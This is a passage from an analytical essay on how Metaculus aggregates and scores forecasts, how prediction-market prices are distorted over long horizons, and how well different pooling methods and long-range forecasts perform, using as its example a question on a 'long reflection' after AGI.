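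If the 2% forecast is the most recent of the 31, it has about 10% of the weight. That is enough to shift the median a little, but a forecast of 0.1% would have the same effect if all the forecasts near the median are above 2%. This protects the community prediction from people who enter wild numbers. It also means that someone with an excellent reason for an extreme forecast has no more influence than someone with a weak reason for a moderate one on the same side of the median.

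*Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* notes that one forecaster will probably move the community prediction quite a bit when there are ten in total, and less when there are hundreds. Under the formula, the newest of ten forecasters has about 20% of the weight. The extinction question had 142 forecasters in November 2025, and the newest of that many has about 4.5%.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts but not on their dates. If nobody had entered a forecast on the long-reflection question since the Focus Week in July 2024, the newest six would still carry half the weight, despite all being more than two years old. Users can make an old forecast count as new by "reaffirming" it, which means entering the same number again. If the person with the oldest of the 31 forecasts did this, their share of the weight would rise from 0.1% to 10%. But according to Metaculus'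 *Now you can reaffirm your predictions*, reaffirming has no effect on the user's own score, so people do it mainly as a favour to readers.

A median can hide disagreement, as it did on will_aldred's extinction question. In October 2024 the question had 70 forecasters, a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. If both figures use the same weights, half the weight is on forecasts of 1% or less, so the other half must average at least 25%. The 5% forecast on the long-reflection question might hide a similar split, so its median and mean are worth comparing.

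### Dates, numbers and bots

To forecast a date or a quantity, the user draws a curve that shows how likely each value is, using up to five bell-shaped pieces. Metaculus averages the curves, again giving more weight to recent forecasts. The community's median date is the one that splits the area under the averaged curve in half.

The same forecasters can therefore produce different community forecasts depending on whether Metaculus asks if an event will happen by a certain date or when it will happen. Suppose three forecasters with equal weights give 2%, 4% and 60% probabilities that an event will happen before 2036. If Metaculus asks whether it will happen by then, the community prediction is the median, 4%. If Metaculus asks when it will happen, the averaged curve puts 22% before 2036, because the third forecaster's 60% raises the average. The community's dates for AGI come from such averages,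 while the 5% for a long reflection is a median, so an optimistic or pessimistic minority has much more influence on the AGI dates than on the long reflection forecast.

For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. It doesn't rescale separate questions that it displays as a group, even if only one of them can resolve Yes.

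Bots can forecast on the site, but Metaculus leaves them out of the community prediction by default. It also used to publish a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good track records. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024, and users can now see it only in a tool for comparing ways of combining forecasts. An old "Metaculus prediction" quoted in an essay could refer to either forecast.

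### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance, which for a yes-or-no question means 50%. Metaculus scales it so that 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, which fixes the formula:

Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she enters 5% and the answer is No, p is 0.95 and she scores about +93. If the answer is Yes, p is 0.05 and she scores −332. The last two columns of the table show her expected score if the true chance of a long reflection is 5% or 1%.

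| Forecast | Score if No | Score if Yes | Average if the chance is 5% | Average if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +93 | −332 | +71 | +88 |
| 1% | +99 | −564 | +65 | +92 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | +50 | +90 |

In each of the last two columns, the honest forecast has the best average. Someone who copies the community's 5% without thinking can also expect +71 if the community is right. The median Baseline score on Metaculus was +17 as of November 2023. A high Baseline score on a question like this one mostly reflects how unlikely the event is, and a forecaster can earn many points by seeking out such questions.

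The Peer score removes that advantage by comparing forecasters with each other. It is 100 times the amount by which a person's log score, in natural logarithms, exceeds the average of everyone else's on the question. If everyone else enters 5%, a person who enters 1% earns +4 if the answer is No and −161 if it is Yes. The 1% forecast beats the crowd on average only if the true chance is below 2.5%. The Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so nobody can gain just because a question is easy.

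In late 2023, Metaculus replaced an older points system with two scores, Baseline and Peer, to recognise different kinds of forecaster. One ranking adds up each person's Baseline scores, which favours people who forecast on a great many questions. The other averages their Peer scores, so a person who researches a few questions deeply can also do well.

### The rewards on a question that lasts eleven years

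These scores give a forecaster the right incentive in principle, but the incentive to spend an afternoon on the long-reflection question is very weak.

Correcting a small probability adds little to a forecaster's score. If the community says 5% and research shows that 1% is right, switching improves the forecaster's average Baseline score by about 3.6 points. Research that correctly moves a forecast from 40% to 70% improves it by more than 26 points. Someone who wants a better score therefore has more reason to research questions where the community might be badly wrong near the middle of the scale. But the fivefold difference between 5% and 1% still matters to anyone planning around a long reflection.

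Metaculus also averages scores over the whole time a question is open and counts the period before a person's first forecast as zero. The sister question is open from July 2024 to January 2036, about 11.4 years. On the same timetable, each year that the better forecast stays in place adds only about 0.3 points to the final Baseline score. Someone who made their first forecast in October 2026 would already have missed nearly a fifth of the scoring period.

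If a question resolves early, the remaining time also counts as zero. This rule exists because many questions can resolve Yes at any moment but can resolve No only at the end. Without it, people forecasting whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 could enter nearly 100% at first, when only a Yes could settle the question, and lower their forecasts near the deadline. The long-reflection question is less open to this trick because it asks about a fixed point, five years after AGI, but the rule would still shrink the scores. If AGI arrived at the start of 2028 and Metaculus resolved the question at the start of 2033, the remaining three years would count as zero, and a forecaster who had entered 5% from the beginning would get +68 instead of +93 for a No.

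Metaculus offers no prizes or medals for a question series like this one, so forecasters can't win money to make up for the wait. In a Metaculus tournament, people with positive total Peer scores divide a prize pool in proportion to the squares of those totals. The question might still count towards the site-wide accuracy medals, which Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* sorts by duration into categories of one, two, five, ten or more years. A question open for over eleven years is too long for the ten-year category, so any medal would come even later. The Peer ranking also divides a person's total by at least 30 questions' worth of forecasting. Correctly moving from 5% to 1% gains about 2.5 Peer points on average, which would add less than 0.1 to a person's ranking score, or nothing if Metaculus annuls the question.

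Copying the community forecast is much easier. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports that one of its authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by entering the community median on every question. That was under the old points system, but Metaculus still says that people could get decent scores by copying, because the community prediction is better than most of the individual forecasts in it. To discourage copying, many tournament questions hide the community prediction for a long initial period, and some give extra credit for forecasting during that period.

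*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* warns that copying the community prediction makes it slower to respond to news, because people who copy tend not to come back and update. Suppose the community prediction is 5%, with half the weight of the original 31 forecasts above that, and ten newcomers copy it. Their copies now have 63% of the total weight. If important news then leads the next people to enter 20%, the community prediction stays at exactly 5% until the sixth of them does so.

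It is unclear how many forecasters have copied the median on the long-reflection question. Copying makes sense for someone collecting points, but this question offers so few that a point collector might not bother with it. The same paper observes that people who forecast for personal satisfaction would soon get bored of entering the median every time. The 31 people who did forecast probably found the subject interesting or wanted to help. That is a reason to expect sincere answers, but it doesn't guarantee careful ones. Returning every few months to correct a small probability will improve a forecaster's score only slightly.

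### How a market price forms

Prediction markets combine opinions through trading. On Polymarket, people trade with cryptocurrency worth real dollars. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't, so a pair with one of each always pays $1. If one trader offers 5 cents for Yes and another offers 95 cents for No, their combined $1 pays for a pair, and each gets the share they wanted. The price of Yes is then 5 cents, which people usually read as a probability of 5%.

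A trader who thinks the true chance is 2% values a No share at 98 cents, so she expects to profit by buying one at 95 cents. Her purchase pushes the price of No up and the price of Yes down. Traders who think Yes is too cheap do the opposite, and the price settles where the remaining buyers of Yes and No roughly balance. Unlike on Metaculus, a very confident person can have more influence by risking more money, so the price gives more weight to people who are rich or bold, as well as to people who know a lot.

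Manifold uses play money, and a program always takes the other side of a trade, so users can trade even when nobody else is around. A simple version of this program holds a stock of Yes and No shares and sets the price of Yes to the fraction of the stock that is No shares. If it holds 950 Yes shares and 50 No shares, Yes costs 0.05. When a trader buys shares, the program turns each unit of money into one Yes and one No share and adds both to its stock. It then gives the trader enough shares of the kind they want to bring the product of its two holdings back to its previous value. Manifold's own formula is a variation on this one.

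In this example, an enthusiast can double the price of Yes from 5% to 10% by spending 23 units. A sceptic has to spend 296 units on No shares to push it back to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, those shares pay 319 units, a profit of only 23. Raising the price of an unlikely event therefore takes much less money than lowering it again.

### Money that is tied up for years

A profit of 23 on 296 might be attractive if the money came back next week, but a market on a long reflection could take ten years to pay out. A trader who buys No at 95 cents can gain at most 5 cents, or about 0.5% a year over a decade. The same 95 cents would grow to $1.41 in a savings account paying 4%, so even someone certain that there will be no long reflection would be better off saving the money.

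If the market pays no interest, a Yes share is worth p/(1 + r)^T to a trader today and a No share is worth (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T, where p is her probability, r is the yearly return she could earn elsewhere, and T is the number of years until the payout. The table shows the prices at which someone who puts the probability at 5% and plans to hold her shares until the end would want to trade.

| Years to payout | Return elsewhere | She buys Yes if it costs less than | She buys No if Yes costs more than |
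|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 5 | 4% | 4.1 cents | 22 cents |
| 10 | 4% | 3.4 cents | 36 cents |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 cents | 63 cents |

Suppose a trader believes an event has a 5% chance of happening, the market resolves in ten years, and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. She has no reason to trade while Yes costs between 3.4 and 36 cents. Most of that range is above 5 cents, so prices for distant, unlikely events tend to be too high. If a market showed 15% for a long reflection while Metaculus showed 5%, the gap would be weak evidence that traders were more optimistic than Metaculus forecasters.

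Traders don't always have to wait for the outcome. A trader who thinks Yes is overpriced, and expects others to notice within a few months, can buy No now and sell it at a profit if the price of Yes falls. This works well when news such as a vote or a court ruling is expected soon. For a question about a long reflection, there may be no decisive news for years, so she would be relying on other traders to change their minds without it.

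A market can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money people have staked. If the interest matched what traders could earn elsewhere, the range would shrink to exactly 5 cents. Manifold has at times lent users back part of the play money in their open bets, which has a similar effect because users can use that money again.

Metaculus avoids the problem entirely because a forecast there ties up no money. Someone who believes the probability is 1% can enter 1% today and lose nothing by waiting until 2036. But she also gains almost nothing, so she has little reason to make the effort. A wrong community prediction on a question this distant can therefore survive, as can a wrong market price, which is expensive to correct.

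### What a payout would be worth after transformative AI

If people expect transformative AI to raise the return on ordinary investments to 10% a year, they have even less reason to leave money in a prediction market. The price could then be as low as 2 cents or as high as 63 without attracting a trader who thinks the probability is 5%, as the table's last row shows.

The value of money itself might also change, and by different amounts depending on the answer. Traders care about what a dollar will do for them. If a dollar is worth a to a trader in worlds with a long reflection and b in worlds without one, then, leaving interest aside, the price at which she is indifferent between Yes and No is

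price = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whether the question resolves Yes or No, she will pay up to 5 cents for a Yes contract that pays $1 when she believes Yes has a 5% chance. But a world that undertakes a long reflection may also be one in which AI has made everyone rich, so an extra dollar there may be worth less to her. If it is worth half as much, she will pay at most 2.6 cents.

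The bias could also go the other way. In some of the worlds without a long reflection, a small group has taken control and old financial claims are worthless. If this happens in a third of those worlds, and a dollar is worth the same in all the others, the indifference price for someone who gives a long reflection a 5% chance rises to 7.3 cents. Working out the correct adjustment requires forecasting the economy in each case, which is at least as hard as the original question.

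The problem is most extreme for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a Yes share. A trader who thought extinction 60% likely would have no financial reason to pay a cent for one, so a market price near zero would be almost no evidence of how worried traders were. Nobody would be alive to benefit from Metaculus points either, so a forecaster who cared only about points would enter 0.1%. The mean of 13.2% on will_aldred's extinction question indicates that some forecasters entered much higher numbers. They could never have been rewarded for being right, so they were most likely reporting what they believed.

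## Combining forecasts that disagree

The 5% that Metaculus showed for a long reflection is a median, and another way of combining the same forecasts could have produced a very different number. Metaculus does not publish the individual forecasts, so this example uses five hypothetical ones: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%.

### Four ways to combine five numbers

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by five, which is 56.1/5, or 11.2%. The median is the middle forecast, 5%.

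The geometric mean of odds combines the forecasts after converting them to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1.5. Multiplying the second numbers together gives about 25.4 million, and the fifth root of that is 30.3. The combined odds are therefore 1 to 30.3, which is a probability of 1/31.3, or 3.2%. Averaging the log odds (the logarithms of the odds) and converting back gives the same answer.

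Extremizing moves a combined forecast further from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power. With a factor of 1.5, odds of 1 to 30.3 become 1 to 30.3^1.5, or about 1 to 166, which is a probability of 0.6%.

The table also shows what happens if the most sceptical person lowers their forecast from 0.1% to 0.01%, or if the most optimistic person raises theirs from 40% to 80%.

| Method | Original five | 0.1% becomes 0.01% | 40% becomes 80% |
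|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.2% | 11.2% | 19.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecasts. If the sceptic moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the mean falls by less than 0.02 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds falls by more than a third, because it depends on proportional changes in the odds. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptic has good reasons for the lower forecast, but misleading if they just meant "basically no". A forecast of one in a billion would lower the geometric mean to 0.2%, though Metaculus prevents this by not accepting forecasts below 0.1%.

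### When the mean is right

The best method for combining forecasts depends on why people disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each common method gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when the forecasts describe different cases and only one applies. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim is 30% likely to be true of one and 80% likely to be true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the combined probability is 55%.

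Forecasts of a long reflection may disagree because forecasters read the question differently. Suppose, as before, that strict readers give 1% and loose readers give 30%. If there is a 60% chance that the administrators will apply the strict reading, the right forecast is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30%, or 12.6%. A geometric mean would be wrong here, because the 1% is not an estimate of what will happen under the loose reading. The arithmetic mean suited the reference classes earlier for the same reason.

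When five people have thought about the same event and already allowed for other points of view, however, their forecasts are all estimates of the same number, and nobody thinks that exactly one of the five people must be right.

### What the median ignores

The median uses only the order of the forecasts. If the 10% and 40% became 90% and 99%, it would still be 5%.

*Metaculus and medians* illustrates the drawback of reporting medians with a question about how many people would catch monkeypox in 2022. The community's median was about 248,000 infections, but the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million, which raised the average to about 1.7 million. A health service deciding how much vaccine to buy would care about those extreme cases. The essay also gives a good reason to report medians, which is that a few users could otherwise multiply the headline figure by entering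 absurdly high numbers.

### New evidence and the geometric mean

Log odds measure the strength of evidence. If forecasters start from the same probability and then learn different things, each person's log odds equal the starting log odds plus the strength of what they learned. Averaging the forecasters' log odds therefore gives the forecast of an imaginary person with evidence of average strength, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains.

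The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same answer whether forecasters update on shared news before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose all five forecasters agree that a new treaty on space settlement doubles the odds of a long reflection. Doubling each forecaster's odds and then taking the geometric mean gives 6.2%, and so does combining the original forecasts and then doubling the odds. With the mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 17.4% and combining first gives 20.2%. The order doesn't matter for the median either, because doubling everyone's odds leaves the same person in the middle.

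But the news is also evidence about which forecasters are more credible. The person at 40% had more reason to expect the treaty than the person at 0.1%, so they should gain some weight when it happens. If the five forecasters' weights change in proportion to the probability each gave the treaty, the mean is 20.2% in either order. The order matters only when people keep the weights equal after the news.

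*Support for geometric pooling* finds that the geometric mean keeps an advantage over the mean even when people start from different probabilities or share different amounts of information. But no formula works in every case. In Ord's counterexample, a dealer gives three people one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and whoever has the king wins. The first two look at their own cards and each say there is a 50% chance that the third person will win. Either would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third person must have it. The right answer is therefore 100%, but every method in the table would give 50%.

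### When to extremize

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) first argues that forecasters' errors tend to pull the mean towards 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, an error can raise a forecast by at most one point but can lower it by far more. The median mostly avoids this problem.

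Their other reason also applies to the median and the geometric mean. Forecasters know they are missing information, so they keep their forecasts closer to 50%. If a hundred people say 60%, each for a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%. When forecasters multiply their log odds by some fraction to allow for what they don't know, multiplying the combined log odds by the inverse of that fraction reverses the adjustment.

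Baron and colleagues estimated the extremizing factor from 80 two-option questions in the first year of the Good Judgment Project. For people who rated themselves as more expert on a question, the best factor for the median was 1.78, which would mean they had shrunk their log odds to about 56% of full strength. For the others it was 2.34. Extremizing the experts' median improved its Brier score from 0.176 to 0.160.

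A companion study by Ville Satopää and colleagues applied a factor to the geometric mean of odds, using forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the result had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and some more complicated methods. The best factor was between 1.2 and 3.9. In both studies the researchers chose the factor after they knew the outcomes, so the improvement looks larger than a forecaster could have expected in advance.

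*Every pooling rule has its world* shows why the range is so wide. If two people start at 50% and find independent evidence, it is correct to multiply their odds, which is the same as extremizing the geometric mean of their odds by a factor of 2. If they have only read the same article, the factor should be 1. If both tend to exaggerate, it may need to be below 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, in its model, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm.

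For rare events, the direction of extremizing also matters. Suppose two forecasters both start at 2.2%, the estimate from the reference classes, and each finds independent evidence that raises their forecast to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Together they multiply the odds by about 5.5, so the combined forecast should be 11%. Extremizing 5% away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 would lower it to 1.2%, even though both forecasters found reasons to raise it.

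The remedy is to move the combined forecast away from the starting probability. The next table shows the results for the 3.2% from the five forecasts, still with a factor of 1.5, using three starting probabilities from the reference classes.

| Starting probability | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 9.9% |
| 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 10.5% | 1.7% |
| 50% (the usual method) | 0.6% |

Forecasters can't agree on the starting probability for a long reflection, so they can't agree on whether extremizing should raise or lower the forecast. That seems a strong reason not to extremize.

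### Results on Metaculus questions

The scores below come from 899 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved by about the end of 2021. All five methods give more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does.

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | −0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | −0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | −0.370 |
| Extremized by 1.55, away from 50% | 0.111 | −0.350 |
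| Extremized by about 1.7, away from 36% | 0.106 | −0.340 |

The 36% in the last row is the share of these questions that resolved Yes. The factor comes from a result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, which gives about 1.5 for a crowd of five and 1.7 for a crowd of 31. It is a worst-case guarantee, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less information than the last. It was encouraging that a factor from theory worked so well, but nobody could have known the 36% exactly beforehand.

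Much of extremizing's success also comes from the site's early years. By one measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards. On a recent batch of 330 questions from the same period of testing, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.090, the median 0.091 and the mean 0.094. A fairer test of extremizing used the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions to adjust forecasts on later ones. Over about 200 questions, its scores were almost the same as those of the median or the plain geometric mean.

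These averages cover many questions with forecasts between 10% and 90%, where all the methods give similar answers, so they are weak evidence about a question where the methods disagree by a factor of nearly 20.

### How much a larger crowd helps

A crowd of 31 forecasters is small for Metaculus. In an earlier version of this data, only about one in ten resolved questions had fewer than 34. Whether that matters depends on how quickly accuracy improves as more people join.

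An analysis of 626 yes-or-no questions, all lasting less than a year, recorded the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so the effect could be close to zero. Questions that attract more forecasters may also be easier, so the analysis also followed 163 questions as they gained forecasters.

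| Forecasters so far | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Some of this improvement must come from news that arrived while the crowds were growing, but most of it came by the time there were eight forecasters. The long-reflection question has 31 forecasts. Because recent forecasts get more weight, these cancel random error only about as well as 17 equally weighted forecasts would, but that is still more than eight.

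If the trend held, doubling the crowd from 31 to 62 forecasters would improve the Brier score by about 0.012. The gain can't be that large for such a small probability, because even correcting a forecast from 5% to 1% improves the score by only 0.0016 on average. It is safer to conclude that having only 31 forecasters is not by itself a good reason to dismiss the 5%.

### Choosing or weighting the best forecasters

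A smaller group of better forecasters might beat the whole crowd. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give five reasons for the Good Judgment Project's success, including finding talented people, training, teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts.

A Metaculus employee tested whether a small group of top forecasters could beat the crowd, using 1,033 questions that each had at least 50 forecasters. For each question, he ranked users by the reputation they had before it opened, then took the median forecast of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. The top five did worse than the combined forecast of everyone else. The top 30 did better than the rest of the crowd on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no selected group clearly beat the full crowd. Removing the users with the worst reputations also made the forecast slightly less accurate, perhaps because new users start with a low reputation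 and some of them know something useful.

The reputation score also measured participation, so a better measure of skill might produce a different result. In 2014, Mannes and colleagues found that a select crowd did slightly better than a whole one across 90 other data sets. But picking the best third of only 31 people would leave about ten, and small groups did poorly in the Metaculus test.

Weighting includes every forecaster but gives those with good records more influence. Metaculus's former weighted forecast, which it also extremized, scored better than the community median on most groups of questions in the same test. The weights are hard to estimate because past scores depend a lot on luck, and researchers often find that a simple average does as well as a carefully weighted one.

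Weights matter more when there are few forecasters and they disagree widely. Counting the 40% forecaster twice raises the geometric mean of the five from 3.2% to 5.2%, while counting the 0.1% forecaster twice lowers it to 1.8%. Giving either of them extra weight requires a good reason, and a record of forecasting elections a few months ahead is a fairly weak one on this subject.

### Detecting a change of opinion

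Old forecasts can be out of date, but discarding them after a fixed time wastes information when nothing has happened. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025) propose a method for estimating when the crowd last changed its mind. It sorts forecasts into five bands, each 20 percentage points wide, and compares the mix of bands before and after each possible moment to get the probability that the last change came then. A forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the last change, and the combined forecast is the weighted median.

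On a question from 2017 about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, many users entered new forecasts in early August. The method gave weights of at least 0.8 to forecasts made after that burst and less than 0.25 to earlier ones. Across 650 Metaculus questions, it had an average Brier score of 0.137. The plain median and the median of the most recent 20% of forecasts both scored 0.143, and a median that gave steadily less weight to older forecasts scored 0.151.

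The questions had an average of 893 forecasts each, which was plenty of data for detecting a change. With 31 forecasts, only a large change would be detectable. The bands are also too wide for forecasts of a long reflection. If the whole crowd moved from 2% to 15%, every forecast would stay in the lowest band and the method would detect no change. Bands of equal width in log odds would work better. The method can only track the crowd's forecasts, so it also reproduces the crowd's mistakes, as Hassoun and colleagues point out.

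### Who is in the crowd

Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Suppose a typical forecaster's odds are wrong by a factor of 5 in one direction or the other. If 31 forecasters make independent errors, the geometric mean of their odds is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.3. If 30% of the variance in their errors is shared, it is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5. Adding a million more forecasters with the same shared error would reduce that only to 2.4.

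Hassoun and colleagues suggest treating Metaculus forecasts as partial observations of the evidence forecasters share, rather than of the event itself. This fits the long-reflection question well because nobody has private information about how governments will behave five years after AGI, and most people who know the term "long reflection" probably learned it from MacAskill, Ord or people who had read them.

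The 31 forecasters may share biases as well as evidence. People who seek out this question are more likely than most to take AGI and moral philosophy seriously, and less likely to have experience negotiating treaties. They might overestimate how much governments care about the distant future, or they might underestimate it because they have read so many objections. Metaculus does not publish their backgrounds, so this description of them and the direction of any error are guesses.

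Forecasters may also share habits. Metaculus users strongly favor multiples of five, so some of the forecasts behind the 5% may have been rounded from 3% or 7%. Users also choose the existing median more often than expected by chance. However, the spread of forecasts did not narrow as more people joined a question, which suggests that copying was not widespread.

One partial remedy is to add forecasters from other backgrounds and give each group equal weight. Suppose 25 people from one background say 5% and six diplomats say 1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.7% if each person has equal weight, and 2.3% if each group does. Weighting the groups equally makes sense if most of the error is shared within each group, because extra members then add little information. This weighting would not remove a mistake that both groups make.

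### A rule for small probabilities

When forecasts are below about 10%, the first step is to check whether the forecasters all answered the same question. If they read it differently, the forecasts can be grouped by reading and averaged, with each group weighted by how likely its reading is to apply. If they read it the same way and can explain their numbers, the geometric mean of odds is appropriate. If they are anonymous, the median is a better choice, because a reader can't tell a researched 0.1% from a careless one.

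Extremizing is justified only if the same crowd has been underconfident on similar questions, and the forecast should then move away from an agreed starting probability rather than from 50%. For the five imaginary forecasters, this rule gives 3.2% if someone can question them and 5% if nobody can. For the 31 Metaculus forecasters, it gives the 5% that the site already shows, provided they all had the same event in mind.

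## How accurate long-range forecasts and AI forecasts have been

Even the best way of combining 31 forecasts gives a poor answer if none of the forecasters can predict far enough ahead. Past forecasts are some evidence of how far ahead people can predict, but most of them resolved within about a year, and hardly any concerned how governments would respond to a new technology.

### Metaculus on AI questions

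A March 2023 analysis of Metaculus found that the community prediction's average Brier score was 0.126 across all subjects and 0.237 on artificial intelligence. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. About 36.5% of the AI questions resolved Yes, so forecasting 36.5% on all of them would have scored 0.365 × 0.635, or 0.232, slightly better than the community prediction. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that share in advance.

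Scores also depend on how long before resolution people made their forecasts. The table gives the community's Brier score at several times before resolution, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before resolution | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
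| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | – |

Only eight questions had a forecast from five years ahead, and none were about AI. With so few questions, one bad miss could account for much of the poor average score of 0.278. A single forecast of 5% on an event that then happened would add 0.11. Each row also covers a different set of questions. Questions that stay open for years resolve Yes less often, which should make them easier to score well on, but scores mostly got worse at longer range.

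By default, Metaculus's track record page shows the score at the moment of resolution, when the outcome is often already clear from the news. The "all times" setting is more useful for judging how accurate the site's forecasts are well before resolution.

Metaculus staff replied in May 2023, using a broader definition of AI questions that gave them 64 yes-or-no questions and a community score of 0.207. They also argued that even perfect forecasters get bad scores on hard questions. When an event's probability is between about 30% and 70%, a perfect forecaster's expected score is worse than 0.207. When the staff simulated the 64 outcomes assuming the community's forecasts were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

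So the data could not show that the community was badly calibrated. But calibration is not enough, because someone who forecasts 36.5% for every question can be calibrated too. The community beat a coin flip by 0.043. If the broader set had about the same share of Yes outcomes, it beat a constant forecast of 36.5% by 0.025, which shows some skill, but not much.

The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a date or a quantity. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. An even spread is fairly easy to beat if the range is wide. The earlier *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that forecasters were too confident on one group of AI questions and were surprised in both directions.

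These figures are out of date, as Metaculus has resolved many more AI questions since. The shortage of scored long-range forecasts is harder to fix. In October 2026, only questions that opened by October 2021 can have scores for forecasts made five years ahead. The long-reflection question requires forecasting more than twice as far ahead.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A good experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes. Old forecasts are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score, and others depend on statistics that governments have stopped collecting reliably.

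The best exception began as a side project of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997, he asked people who followed world politics to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last forecasts could be scored in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The researchers chose things that change slowly but do sometimes change. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of each of 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers counted forecasters who worked on a subject professionally as experts in it. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of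 ten percentage points. About 65% of their answers were zero.

The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One rule predicts that nothing will change. The other uses the true rate of change for the period as the probability in every case, though nobody could have known that rate at the time.

| Subject and distance | Share that changed | No change | True rate | Non-experts | Experts |
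|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

People had some foresight even 25 years ahead, and experts had a lot of it about nuclear weapons. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb within 25 years and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts did no better than non-experts in their forecasts about borders.

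A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well forecasters distinguished cases that changed from cases that didn't. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen case that changed had received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Nuclear experts scored 0.98 on five-year forecasts and 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while non-experts' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, forecasters' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

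To explain why border changes were harder to forecast than nuclear proliferation, Tetlock and colleagues draw on a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs certain technology, a motive, and a way to withstand sanctions or attack, and an expert can check for each of these. Borders change for reasons that vary by region. Forecasting a long reflection seems more like forecasting border changes. The steps that come before it, from control of AI to organisation, can be listed, but nobody has seen a case in which a country met all the conditions.

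The forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. Ten-year forecasts were, on average, within about one percentage point of the true rate for both nuclear weapons and borders. The 25-year forecasts were about six points too high for nuclear weapons and three too low for borders. These errors are small in a study where up to 23% of cases changed, but a six-point error is larger than the 5% forecast for a long reflection.

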